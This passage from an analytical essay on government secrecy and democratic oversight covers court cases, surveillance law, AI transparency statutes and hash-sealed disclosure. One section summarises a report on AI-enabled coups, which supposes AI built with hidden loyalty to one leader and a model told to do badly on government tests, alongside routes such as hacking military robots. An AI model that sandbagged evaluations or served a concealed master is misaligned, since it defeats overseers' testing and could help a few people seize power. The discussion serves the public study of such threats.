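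The National Security Archive's *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence* examines the items one by one. The first concerned the volumes on peace negotiations. Ellsberg had never leaked them, because he feared the administration would use their release as an excuse to break off talks. Another concerned "continuing military plans" for Laos, but the plans dated from 1961, and by 1971 American law forbade sending troops there. The government later published them in full in its own edition of the papers. Its censors also cut a footnote about the weapons Moscow could supply to North Vietnam, but left the identical footnote in another volume.

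Two of the items in Griswold's brief did not justify secrecy because the enemy already knew about them. Griswold warned that the papers referred to American eavesdropping, but North Vietnam had long known that Americans were listening to its radio messages. He also warned against revealing that American generals had considered using nuclear weapons if China attacked Thailand, but the United States had openly threatened China with nuclear weapons several times in the 1950s.

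The National Security Archive, which collects declassified records, has a stake in showing that secrecy was needless, and it was judging with decades of hindsight. The government also had an excuse for the first item, because it said it didn't know which volumes had leaked. But Griswold himself later came to the same view. In a 1989 newspaper article quoted in *The Pentagon Papers* (Prados, 2011), he wrote that he had "never seen any trace of a threat to the national security" from the publication. He added that people who classify documents worry mainly about "governmental embarrassment of one sort or another". He still accepted secrecy for weapons details and for ongoing plans and negotiations.

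His remark about motives is an impression, much like other insiders' estimates of overclassification. It carries more weight than most because he had staked his reputation on the opposite claim.

### The double black box

A judge could at least read Erwin Griswold's 11 items. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council under Joe Biden, is concerned with secret decisions that would be hard to understand even if a judge could see everything. Security agencies are adopting AI quickly and do most of this work in classified settings, as Patel (2025) noted in a review of her book. In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) describes the agencies' ordinary secrecy as an outer box. Inside it is a second box, the AI system, whose reasoning even its makers may be unable to explain.

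AI makes secret security decisions harder for a congressional committee to oversee. When people make the decisions, members can call an official into a closed room and ask why his agency put a man on a watchlist. The official may lie, but he knows the answer. If an AI system gave the man a high score, the official can truthfully say that he doesn't know why. The committee then has to ask how engineers trained the system, how often it is wrong and who can change it, and it needs staff with both a security clearance and the skill to judge the replies.

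Members also have to know that AI was involved. Just Security pointed out that the FBI used AI to process and score tips from the public, but its published privacy assessment for that system did not mention AI.

Courts have a similar problem, because judges usually test a decision by examining the reasons for it, and an AI system's score comes without reasons. If the agency claims the state secrets privilege, a judge who follows *Reynolds* may never examine the secret evidence, and even if she does, she won't find the reasons for the score.

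Secrecy makes abuse hard to tell from error. Suppose a secret AI system picks out the president's opponents for airport searches three times as often as his supporters. The cause might be bad training data, an innocent difference in where the two groups travel, or an instruction that somebody secretly added. To find out which, investigators would need the training records and logs, which the agency would probably classify. Without the system, an official who wanted to harass opponents would have to give orders to colleagues, who might object or keep the messages.

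The inner box is easier to examine than it sounds, however. An auditor can run the system on thousands of invented travellers who differ only in their politics and count how often it flags each group, which nobody can do with a border guard. The outer box may therefore cause most of the harm, because it keeps the auditor out. A fair argument for keeping such a system from the public is that a foreign agent with a copy could run the same experiment to learn how to avoid a search. That argument doesn't apply to an auditor whom the agency can trust with its other secrets.

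### From exclusive access to entrenchment

The worst abuse would be one that nobody could later undo. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, examines how a few people, or even one, might use AI to seize a country. It considers systems well beyond any available at the time, which would beat the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategic planning. It makes no claim about how many leaders would want to try.

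Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to sign, which is one reason coups are rare in established democracies. Elsewhere a small force has sometimes been enough if everyone else stayed out of the way, as in Ghana in 1981, when ten soldiers carried out a coup. AI could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, so rulers would no longer need their cooperation. The path from there to entrenchment, in which nobody can effectively challenge or replace those in power, has four steps, and secrecy matters more to some than to others.

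First, a few people gain exclusive access to the strongest AI. Secrecy helps with this but isn't necessary. The cost of training already limits the number of leading projects, and everyone can know that one company has the best model and that only its executives may use it without safeguards. Davidson and colleagues expected a chief executive to demand such access in the name of productivity, and a head of state to demand it in the name of national security. Anyone who wants fewer people to have access can use the argument about rivals, because outsiders can't check whether security really requires the restriction.

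Second, only those few know what the AI can do, which requires secrecy. In April 2025, when the Forethought report appeared, no rule required American companies to tell the public what their internal models could do. Today, the researchers who build a model know its abilities, but if AI takes over the research, the leaders could keep improving their systems without involving anyone else. They could also tell a model loyal to them to do badly on tests, so that government testers would report a weaker system than the one in use.

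Third, nobody who could stop them objects in time. Rival companies, legislators, judges and generals can all resist, but only if they notice the danger while they are still strong enough to act. Whether this step needs secrecy depends on the route. The table sorts the main routes in the Forethought report, though the report doesn't classify them this way.

| Route to power | How it would work | Does it need secrecy? |
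|---|---|---|
| Military AI that obeys one leader | A president insists that robots and drones put his orders first | No, he can demand it openly as commander-in-chief |
| Hidden loyalty | A company's chief has AI build loyalty to him into each new generation, including the systems the army buys | Yes, until the moment of use |
| Hacking | A group with far better hacking AI takes over other people's military robots | Yes, for the flaws it means to use |
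| Private build-up of weapons | AI designs weapons and automated factories make them | Yes, because others would shut it down |
| Gradual erosion | A government uses AI for propaganda, surveillance and selective prosecution | No, though it helps him deny what he is doing |

Openness would not prevent every kind of entrenchment. The Forethought report describes a scenario in which a popular president orders the civil service to replace its staff with AI that favours his directives. He goes ahead even though newspapers protest and officials resign.

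Fourth, the advantage grows. Once AI can do AI research by itself, each system helps to build a better one. Davidson estimated a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months of this process as three years did at recent rates. A rival four months behind at the start could soon trail by the equivalent of three years, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The leader could widen the gap by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

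Faster research drives this step, and would do so even if the public could see it happening. Secrecy adds time before anyone reacts. A six-month delay in publishing hides six months of progress at the normal pace, but if research ran nine times faster, the same delay would hide what now takes four and a half years. Officials who now think a six-month delay is harmless would have to reconsider if research sped up that much.

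All of this is a forecast, which concedes that the danger is much smaller while several projects are close together. One researcher's 40 per cent estimate is also thin support for the fourth step. The complaint that the unpublished US framework favours incumbents concerns a much milder harm, a commercial advantage that competitors can still challenge. But the forecast does show whose ignorance matters, because people plotting to seize power have to deceive their own employees, legislators and courts. A foreign spy in the laboratory might well learn of the plan before the Senate did, but what Beijing knows makes little difference to the plotters.

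### The case for an unhampered executive

The best-known modern defence of deferring to the executive in a crisis is *Terror in the Balance* (2007), by the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. They argued that only the executive can act with the speed and secrecy an emergency demands, so judges and legislators, who know less and move slowly, should defer until the danger has passed. They also doubted that emergency powers tend to become permanent.

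Posner and Vermeule's argument is strong when officials have only hours to act. If a foreign intelligence service is copying a model's weights, nobody should wait for a committee to meet. But *Reynolds* took years, and a judge could have read the disputed report in an afternoon. Posner and Vermeule could answer that the Cold War was itself the emergency. But that emergency lasted four decades, and the privilege that the Court recognised during it is still in force, which counts against their view that such powers recede. A race to build advanced AI may not have a clear end either.

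In the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the government during a war, and the man who had predicted harm from publication never saw any. But this is only one case, and the papers covered events only up to 1968, so the case tells us little about what would happen if a newspaper published the plan for an upcoming sabotage operation.

Their later book, *The Executive Unbound* (2010), argues that law does little to restrain a modern president but elections and public opinion do a good deal, and that Americans worry too much about tyranny. Justice Potter Stewart had made a similar point about restraint in 1971, when he wrote that on defence and foreign affairs the only effective restraint might be "an informed and critical public opinion". He concluded that a good security system would disclose as much as it could. His conclusion seems the better one, because if voters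 are the main check on the president, hiding a policy from them removes that check.

Posner and Vermeule partly accept this, suggesting that a president who wants people to trust him can choose to disclose more. A president with bad intentions wouldn't, and they might say that his silence would then warn the voters. That could work for a shallow secret such as the US review framework, where everybody knows that seven pages are missing, but not for a deep one, which voters don't know exists. Their confidence that tyranny is unlikely also rests on a history in which leaders needed the cooperation of thousands of people, and the Forethought report predicts that AI will change this.

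### Who checks the overseers?

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar offers a gloomier defence of secrecy. He accepts that officials abuse it, but argues that democracies can't do without it and that the usual remedies only move the problem. Anyone who checks secret decisions must do so in secret, so the public can't tell whether the overseer is diligent, lazy, partisan or captured by the agency. The agency may also not tell the overseer what matters. Appointing someone to watch the overseer creates the same problem again.

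*Reynolds* partly supports him. The justices were supposed to provide oversight but chose not to see the report, and even the judges in 2005, who could read all of it, sided with the government. But the trial judge in the original case had asked to see the report and ruled for the widows when he couldn't, and three justices would have upheld his ruling. Oversight failed because of a rule that six justices chose when they could have chosen a different one.

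The Pentagon Papers case supports Sagar, perhaps more strongly than he would like. Stewart and Justice Byron White cast the deciding votes, and both expected publication to do real damage. White, who had examined the documents the government thought most sensitive, wrote that he was "confident" of it. If Griswold was right in 1989, two well-informed overseers had misjudged the danger. They still reached a good decision because they held the government to a strict standard. Stewart required it to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and White also thought it had not met its heavy burden. In *Reynolds*, the government had to show only a reasonable possibility of harm. An overseer who can't judge the danger well may still do a decent job if officials have to prove their case and lose when they can't.

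The double black box makes Sagar's worry worse, since an overseer with full access to an agency may still not understand its AI. Entrenchment makes it worse still, because Sagar relies partly on insiders to leak when every other check has failed, and a leader who had replaced the staff with AI would have no insiders left.

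## Keeping decisions accountable while details stay secret

A tax office that announced in advance whose returns it would audit would catch few cheats. Voters still have to decide whether they want audits, and how many. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1999) described a general paradox in cases like this. Citizens can't judge some policies, he wrote, because "the act of evaluating defeats the policy", yet a government that hides a policy can't claim that citizens approved it.

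His answer was that the decision to keep a secret should itself be made in public. For example, voters can debate random audits without knowing who will be audited. He and Amy Gutmann had already turned this idea into a test. Officials may keep the details of a policy secret, but they must disclose the policy and the fact that they are withholding details. Citizens can approve the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards. Under this test, a government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval to have them but could keep their locations secret.

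Thompson's test requires more than showing that no narrower secrecy would do. A careful official might decide alone what could safely be published, but Thompson wanted the public to have a say as well. Mokrosinska's *Necessary but Illegitimate* similarly argues that necessity isn't enough to make secrecy legitimate. A 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog separates two complaints about secret government: people can't hold officials to account for what they don't know about, and they lose their part in making the decision. Publishing the details ten years later addresses only the first complaint.

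Six years before *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar objected in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that the test relies on the executive, the very body that citizens want to check. Giving reasons for a secret would sometimes reveal it, which is why agencies refuse to confirm or deny that certain operations exist. The executive will judge when that is so, and it can then decline to give reasons or give reasons too general to explain anything.

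This is a serious objection to relying on the test alone. It has less force where the rival already knows what kind of secret is involved, which is true of most AI security decisions. Beijing knows that Washington tests models, studies Chinese laboratories and could sabotage them. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) also suggests how to question officials who say they are protecting sources and methods. It argues that a source's value depends on the intelligence it provides, and that the intelligence's value depends on how much it influences policy. If officials can't answer hard questions about the intelligence or its influence, particularly before a war, Chinen would heavily discount their claim.

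### Published rules with secret meanings

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, looks like what Thompson wanted. Its judges meet in secret to consider government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. Anyone can read the statute they apply, but suspects don't learn that a judge has approved a wiretap.

From 2006 the court let the NSA collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. It relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everybody's records were relevant because it needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered, and the judges agreed. Americans could read section 215 but not learn how the court interpreted it until June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders.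 Two years later a federal appeals court held that section 215 had never authorised the programme.

James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, came to regret keeping the telephone records programme secret. If the government had explained the programme and its safeguards from the start, he said, "We wouldn't have had the problem we had," according to Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014). His remark is good evidence about that case, since he had strong reason to defend the secrecy. It also suggests that officials hadn't needed to hide the policy from terrorists, who presumably already assumed that Americans might look at telephone records.

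In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and required the government to review every significant opinion of the court for release. Officials can black out passages, and if they still can't publish an opinion, they must normally publish a summary. The judges can also appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government.

A court opinion that the government released in 2013 shows how much a censored ruling can reveal. Judge John Bates wrote it in October 2011, after learning that one NSA programme was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. A foreign spy could do little with that sentence, but Americans learned from it that the court depended on information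 it couldn't trust.

The public waited almost two years for Bates's opinion, and the executive still decides what to black out. But the idea applies easily to AI. Publishing the withheld US review framework would not be enough if officials later decided in private what "state-of-the-art" means. They would also have to publish their interpretations, with model and company names removed.

### What a total can show

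For decades American officials refused to publish even the total budget of the intelligence agencies. William Colby, who ran the CIA in the 1970s, told Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had risen, and that officials would soon be describing their activities in detail. Sagar used this refusal to show how little officials might reveal when citizens ask for reasons.

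In 2007, Congress ordered the director of national intelligence to publish the total intelligence budget, and the office announced that it had been $43.5 billion. The office has published totals since. Colby was right that people would argue about the number, but the argument hasn't forced officials to publish the details. A detailed breakdown reached the newspapers in 2013 because Snowden leaked it. Officials were wrong to insist for half a century that they couldn't publish the total and keep the details secret.

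A total can also mislead. The FBI reported up to 3.4 million searches in 2021 for information about Americans among messages collected under a foreign surveillance programme. The number alarmed people, but more than half came from one investigation into foreign hackers attacking critical infrastructure. The FBI had to explain this to make the figure intelligible, which revealed a little about its work.

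A low figure, such as the 39 flaws that agencies disclosed through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, can be just as misleading without something to compare it with. If officials announced that they had asked companies to delay four models, readers would need to know whether they had reviewed five or fifty, and whether any company had refused.

### Redactions with a reason attached

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. A company may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the complete text for five years.

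Stating what was removed and why is much better than blacking out text without explanation. A critic can accept a redaction explained as "We removed two pages describing where we store model weights, to prevent theft," and object to one explained as "We removed our safety test results to protect trade secrets." The first explanation does little to help a thief, because it doesn't reveal where the weights are stored.

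But the company has to explain a redaction only as far as the concern behind it allows, and the company decides how far that is. This resembles the problem Sagar describes. The law doesn't require anyone to routinely compare the published text with the unredacted version. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but first needs some reason to suspect one.

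Developers give more sensitive material to the state in confidence. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the office is to publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

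In the European Union, developers that sign a voluntary code of practice report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. They send it their risk framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risks, and publish shorter versions where that would help others reduce the risks. Officials must keep the confidential material secret. The code lets companies redact even the AI Office's copy if national security law requires it, so European regulators might never see a test result that the US government had classified.

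Confidential reporting works only if the people who receive the reports read them critically and act. American judges have long had the power to examine classified records when somebody sues for their release, but one legal scholar whom Sagar cites found that in hundreds of cases after 1974, courts upheld the decision to withhold the records nearly every time. The agencies may have been right in most of those cases, but if judges nearly always accept the stated reason, officials don't have to work hard to justify secrecy.

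### Reviewers with clearances

Although legislators can in principle read what the public can't, most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee did not learn that the president had authorised wiretapping without warrants until the press revealed it in December 2005. Ron Wyden, a Democratic member, complained that even serving on the committee did not keep him informed.

Wyden later knew more, but he could only hint at it in public. In May 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, though he couldn't say that he meant the telephone records. In March 2013 he asked Clapper at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered no. Voters couldn't tell who was right until Snowden's leak three months later.

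Alexander Hamilton assumed that one honest member could protect the public by telling his constituents about a conspiracy. Sagar points out that a secret committee can't allow this, since its members would then be free to publish whatever they liked. The committee has to decide what to disclose by some rule, such as a majority vote, and a majority from the president's party may prefer to keep quiet.

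Committees could let a minority of their members publish a bare notice that they object to a secret policy and on what ground, such as that it is illegal. A rival would learn only that Americans disagree about a secret policy. Voters would know which questions to ask, and a notice from members of the president's own party would be hard to dismiss.

Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, have more time than legislators and usually publish a version of their findings. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on the FBI's requests to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four requests, but the inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. He then looked at 29 unrelated requests. The FBI couldn't find the supporting file for four, and he identified apparent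 errors in all the other 25, though the department later judged almost all of these errors immaterial.

Nobody caught the errors in the Page requests while the process was entirely secret, partly because the judges hear only the government's side. An insider with access to the files found them and told the public. But he started looking because the case was a major political controversy, and an obscure AI company with a grievance might not attract the same attention.

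Tobias Gibson, the political scientist who wrote the Good Authority piece, warns that when there are several overseers, each may leave the work to the others. Suppose exposing an abuse is worth 10 to every overseer, whoever does the work, and anyone who investigates loses 2 in effort. A single overseer will investigate. If two overseers can't coordinate and are equally likely to hold back, the standard solution in game theory is for each to investigate 80 per cent of the time, so nobody investigates in 4 per cent of cases. With five overseers, this rises to 13 per cent. The simplest remedy is to give one body a clear duty to investigate and let the others add to its work.

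### Publishing later

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, thought that secrets should expire. He reasoned that publicity eventually stops being harmful, while the public always benefits from being able to judge its officials. He admitted that he could hardly set a time limit for secrets about defence and foreign relations.

Sagar lists ways officials can undermine later efforts to hold them accountable. During the Iran-contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, officials destroyed incriminating documents. Others have written in code. Successors can also protect their friends. In 2001 George W. Bush signed an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier ones, shortly before the archives were due to release Ronald Reagan's. Historians noted that those papers probably covered Iran-contra, and that Bush's father had been Reagan's vice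 president. Barack Obama revoked the order in 2009.

A promise to publish later is worth more if officials set the release date, or the event that will trigger release, when they make the decision, and if somebody other than the president controls the archive. Readers also need a way to check that the document released in ten years is the one officials wrote at the time, and cryptography can provide one.

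### Sealing a document with a fingerprint

A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string of letters and digits. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file. So the string works as a fingerprint, and officials could use it to seal a document in five steps:

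1. They write the document and add a long random number at the end.
2. They run the hash function on the result and publish the fingerprint.
3. They keep the document secret.
4. On the promised date they publish the document, including the random number.
5. Anyone can run the same function and check that the fingerprints match.

The random number stops rivals from finding the secret by guessing. Suppose the secret is one sentence giving the review threshold as a whole-number score from 0 to 100. A rival who guessed the wording could instantly compute the fingerprints of all 101 versions and see which matched. With a long enough random number attached, there would be far too many possibilities to try.

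Officials who wanted to swap documents later would need to prepare two with the same fingerprint. If the fingerprint is 224 bits long, the best general method takes about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts. Computers making a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly 160 million years.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that the model had found flaws in other people's software. Almost all of them were still unfixed, so the researchers couldn't describe them without helping attackers, and they recognised that this made their claims hard to check. For the unfixed flaws and attacks they mentioned, they therefore published fingerprints of the documents behind them. They promised to replace each fingerprint with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

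One of these flaws was in a program that separates the software of cloud customers who share a machine. Readers learned that the flaw existed and what kind of mistake caused it, but not which program to attack.

The company later extended the method to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. The ledger reveals a little more about a flaw at each stage (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | What the public can see |
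|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | Fingerprint and date |
| After it reports the flaw | Also when it found the flaw, how serious the flaw seems and the status of the report |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also the software affected and the type of flaw |
| If Anthropic withdraws the entry | Fingerprint and date remain, marked as withdrawn |

The last row matters more than it seems to, because officials who wanted to look wise could seal ten contradictory forecasts of China's progress and later open only the one that came true. They can't do this if every envelope stays on a public list and readers expect to see all of them opened.

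A fingerprint doesn't show that the document is true, or even that it contains anything. Carlini and colleagues admitted that their files "could be empty" as far as readers could tell. Anthropic's dates are also less reliable than they look, because they come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint. An outside service that recorded when each fingerprint arrived would fix this.

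Better evidence about the secret findings comes from people who have examined them. Anthropic paid six outside security firms to check its findings, and they confirmed 94 per cent of the 6,376 they reviewed. It also reported 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without that check. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported in total, or about one in eight. Anthropic publishes the number fixed, which the US government doesn't collect for the flaws it discloses.

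Governments could use the same method for AI security decisions. Officials could seal their reasons and the test results on the day they asked a company to delay a model. If they said in 2029 that they had made a 2026 request because they feared for the electricity supply, anyone could check whether they had recorded that reason at the time. The public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq would have been harder to defend if everyone had known that a sealed original would be opened.

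Beijing could still learn something from the timing, since a burst of new fingerprints might mean that a crisis was under way. To prevent this, officials could publish a fixed number every week, using fingerprints of blank documents to make up the difference. Readers would see which documents were blank once officials released them. Officials could still refuse to release a document on the promised date, but readers would know which one was missing, and a judge could order officials to produce that exact document.

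### Does oversight weaken a country?

Defenders of secrecy can accept that all these methods work and still fear that a country that uses them will lose to one that doesn't. The political scientist Michael Colaresi (2012) tested a version of this fear in *A Boom with Review*. He collected data on which democracies had legislative oversight of national security, press freedom and freedom of information laws that covered security matters, then compared how they fared in international disputes.

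His statistical model gives each state a strength, much as chess ratings do for players, and the chance that one state wins a dispute with another depends on the gap between their strengths. CAISI used the same formula for AI models and test problems. If good oversight added 0.4 (an invented figure) to a state's strength, its chance of winning an even contest would rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

Colaresi found that democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win disputes than those without it, and inflicted more casualties on their enemies. They did best when they combined competitive elections with institutions that reveal classified information afterwards. His book *Democracy Declassified* (2014) develops the argument and, as Good Authority reports, draws on the history of intelligence oversight in major democracies between 1975 and 2005. Leaders need public support to fight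 or spend money, and citizens have more reason to trust leaders who can't show their evidence yet if they expect to see it eventually.

This is the best evidence available against the claim that oversight weakens a country, but it has limits. Democracies with strong oversight may also be richer, more stable or better governed, and a statistical model can't control for every such difference. Winning a dispute also doesn't show that a state was right to start it. International disputes are also very different from a race between laboratories, where a single stolen file could matter more than public support.

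The findings also support reviewing decisions afterwards, which is easier to reconcile with secrecy than reviewing them beforehand. Gibson, who admired the book, disagreed with Colaresi and wanted Congress to examine policies as they happen. Later review is probably enough for a decision to delay a model, because officials can reverse the delay. It is a poor safeguard against a sabotage operation that starts a war, or against a leader who uses AI to make himself impossible to remove.

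Oversight also requires reviewers who want to know about secret decisions. Helga Hernes, who once headed Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, wrote in a note on Colaresi's book that many politicians and citizens in all democracies abdicate responsibility for covert plans and operations. Most people, she wrote, accept being told only what they need to know, and the few who are informed sometimes regret this lack of interest because it leaves them with the responsibility.

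### What Congress might require

American legislators are becoming more interested in AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Lau and colleagues. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in companies and the intelligence agencies to find out why and inform Congress. An informal group like this can ask questions quickly but can't compel answers.

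The main bill that would compel answers is the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Politico reported in November that she was redrafting it to broaden the rules on reporting safety incidents. The new draft would also make companies disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors with little human involvement, and submit that work to audits. The bill would override only less strict state laws, so it should leave the stronger parts of the California and New York laws in place.

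Audits would be most valuable for recursive self-improvement because outsiders can see little of it. A company needn't release anything while its AI systems develop their successors, so no customer would notice a problem. An auditor with access could report whether people still check the work and how fast it is progressing, without publishing the methods that a Chinese laboratory would want.

Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so she would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to start investigations and issue subpoenas, but not to end a Senate filibuster, which normally takes 60 votes, or to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers.

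The changes that Politico described apply to companies and would not make the government publish its own rules for reviewing models. Congress would need a separate provision for that. It could borrow one from the 2015 surveillance law and require officials to publish every significant interpretation of the rules, with secrets blacked out.
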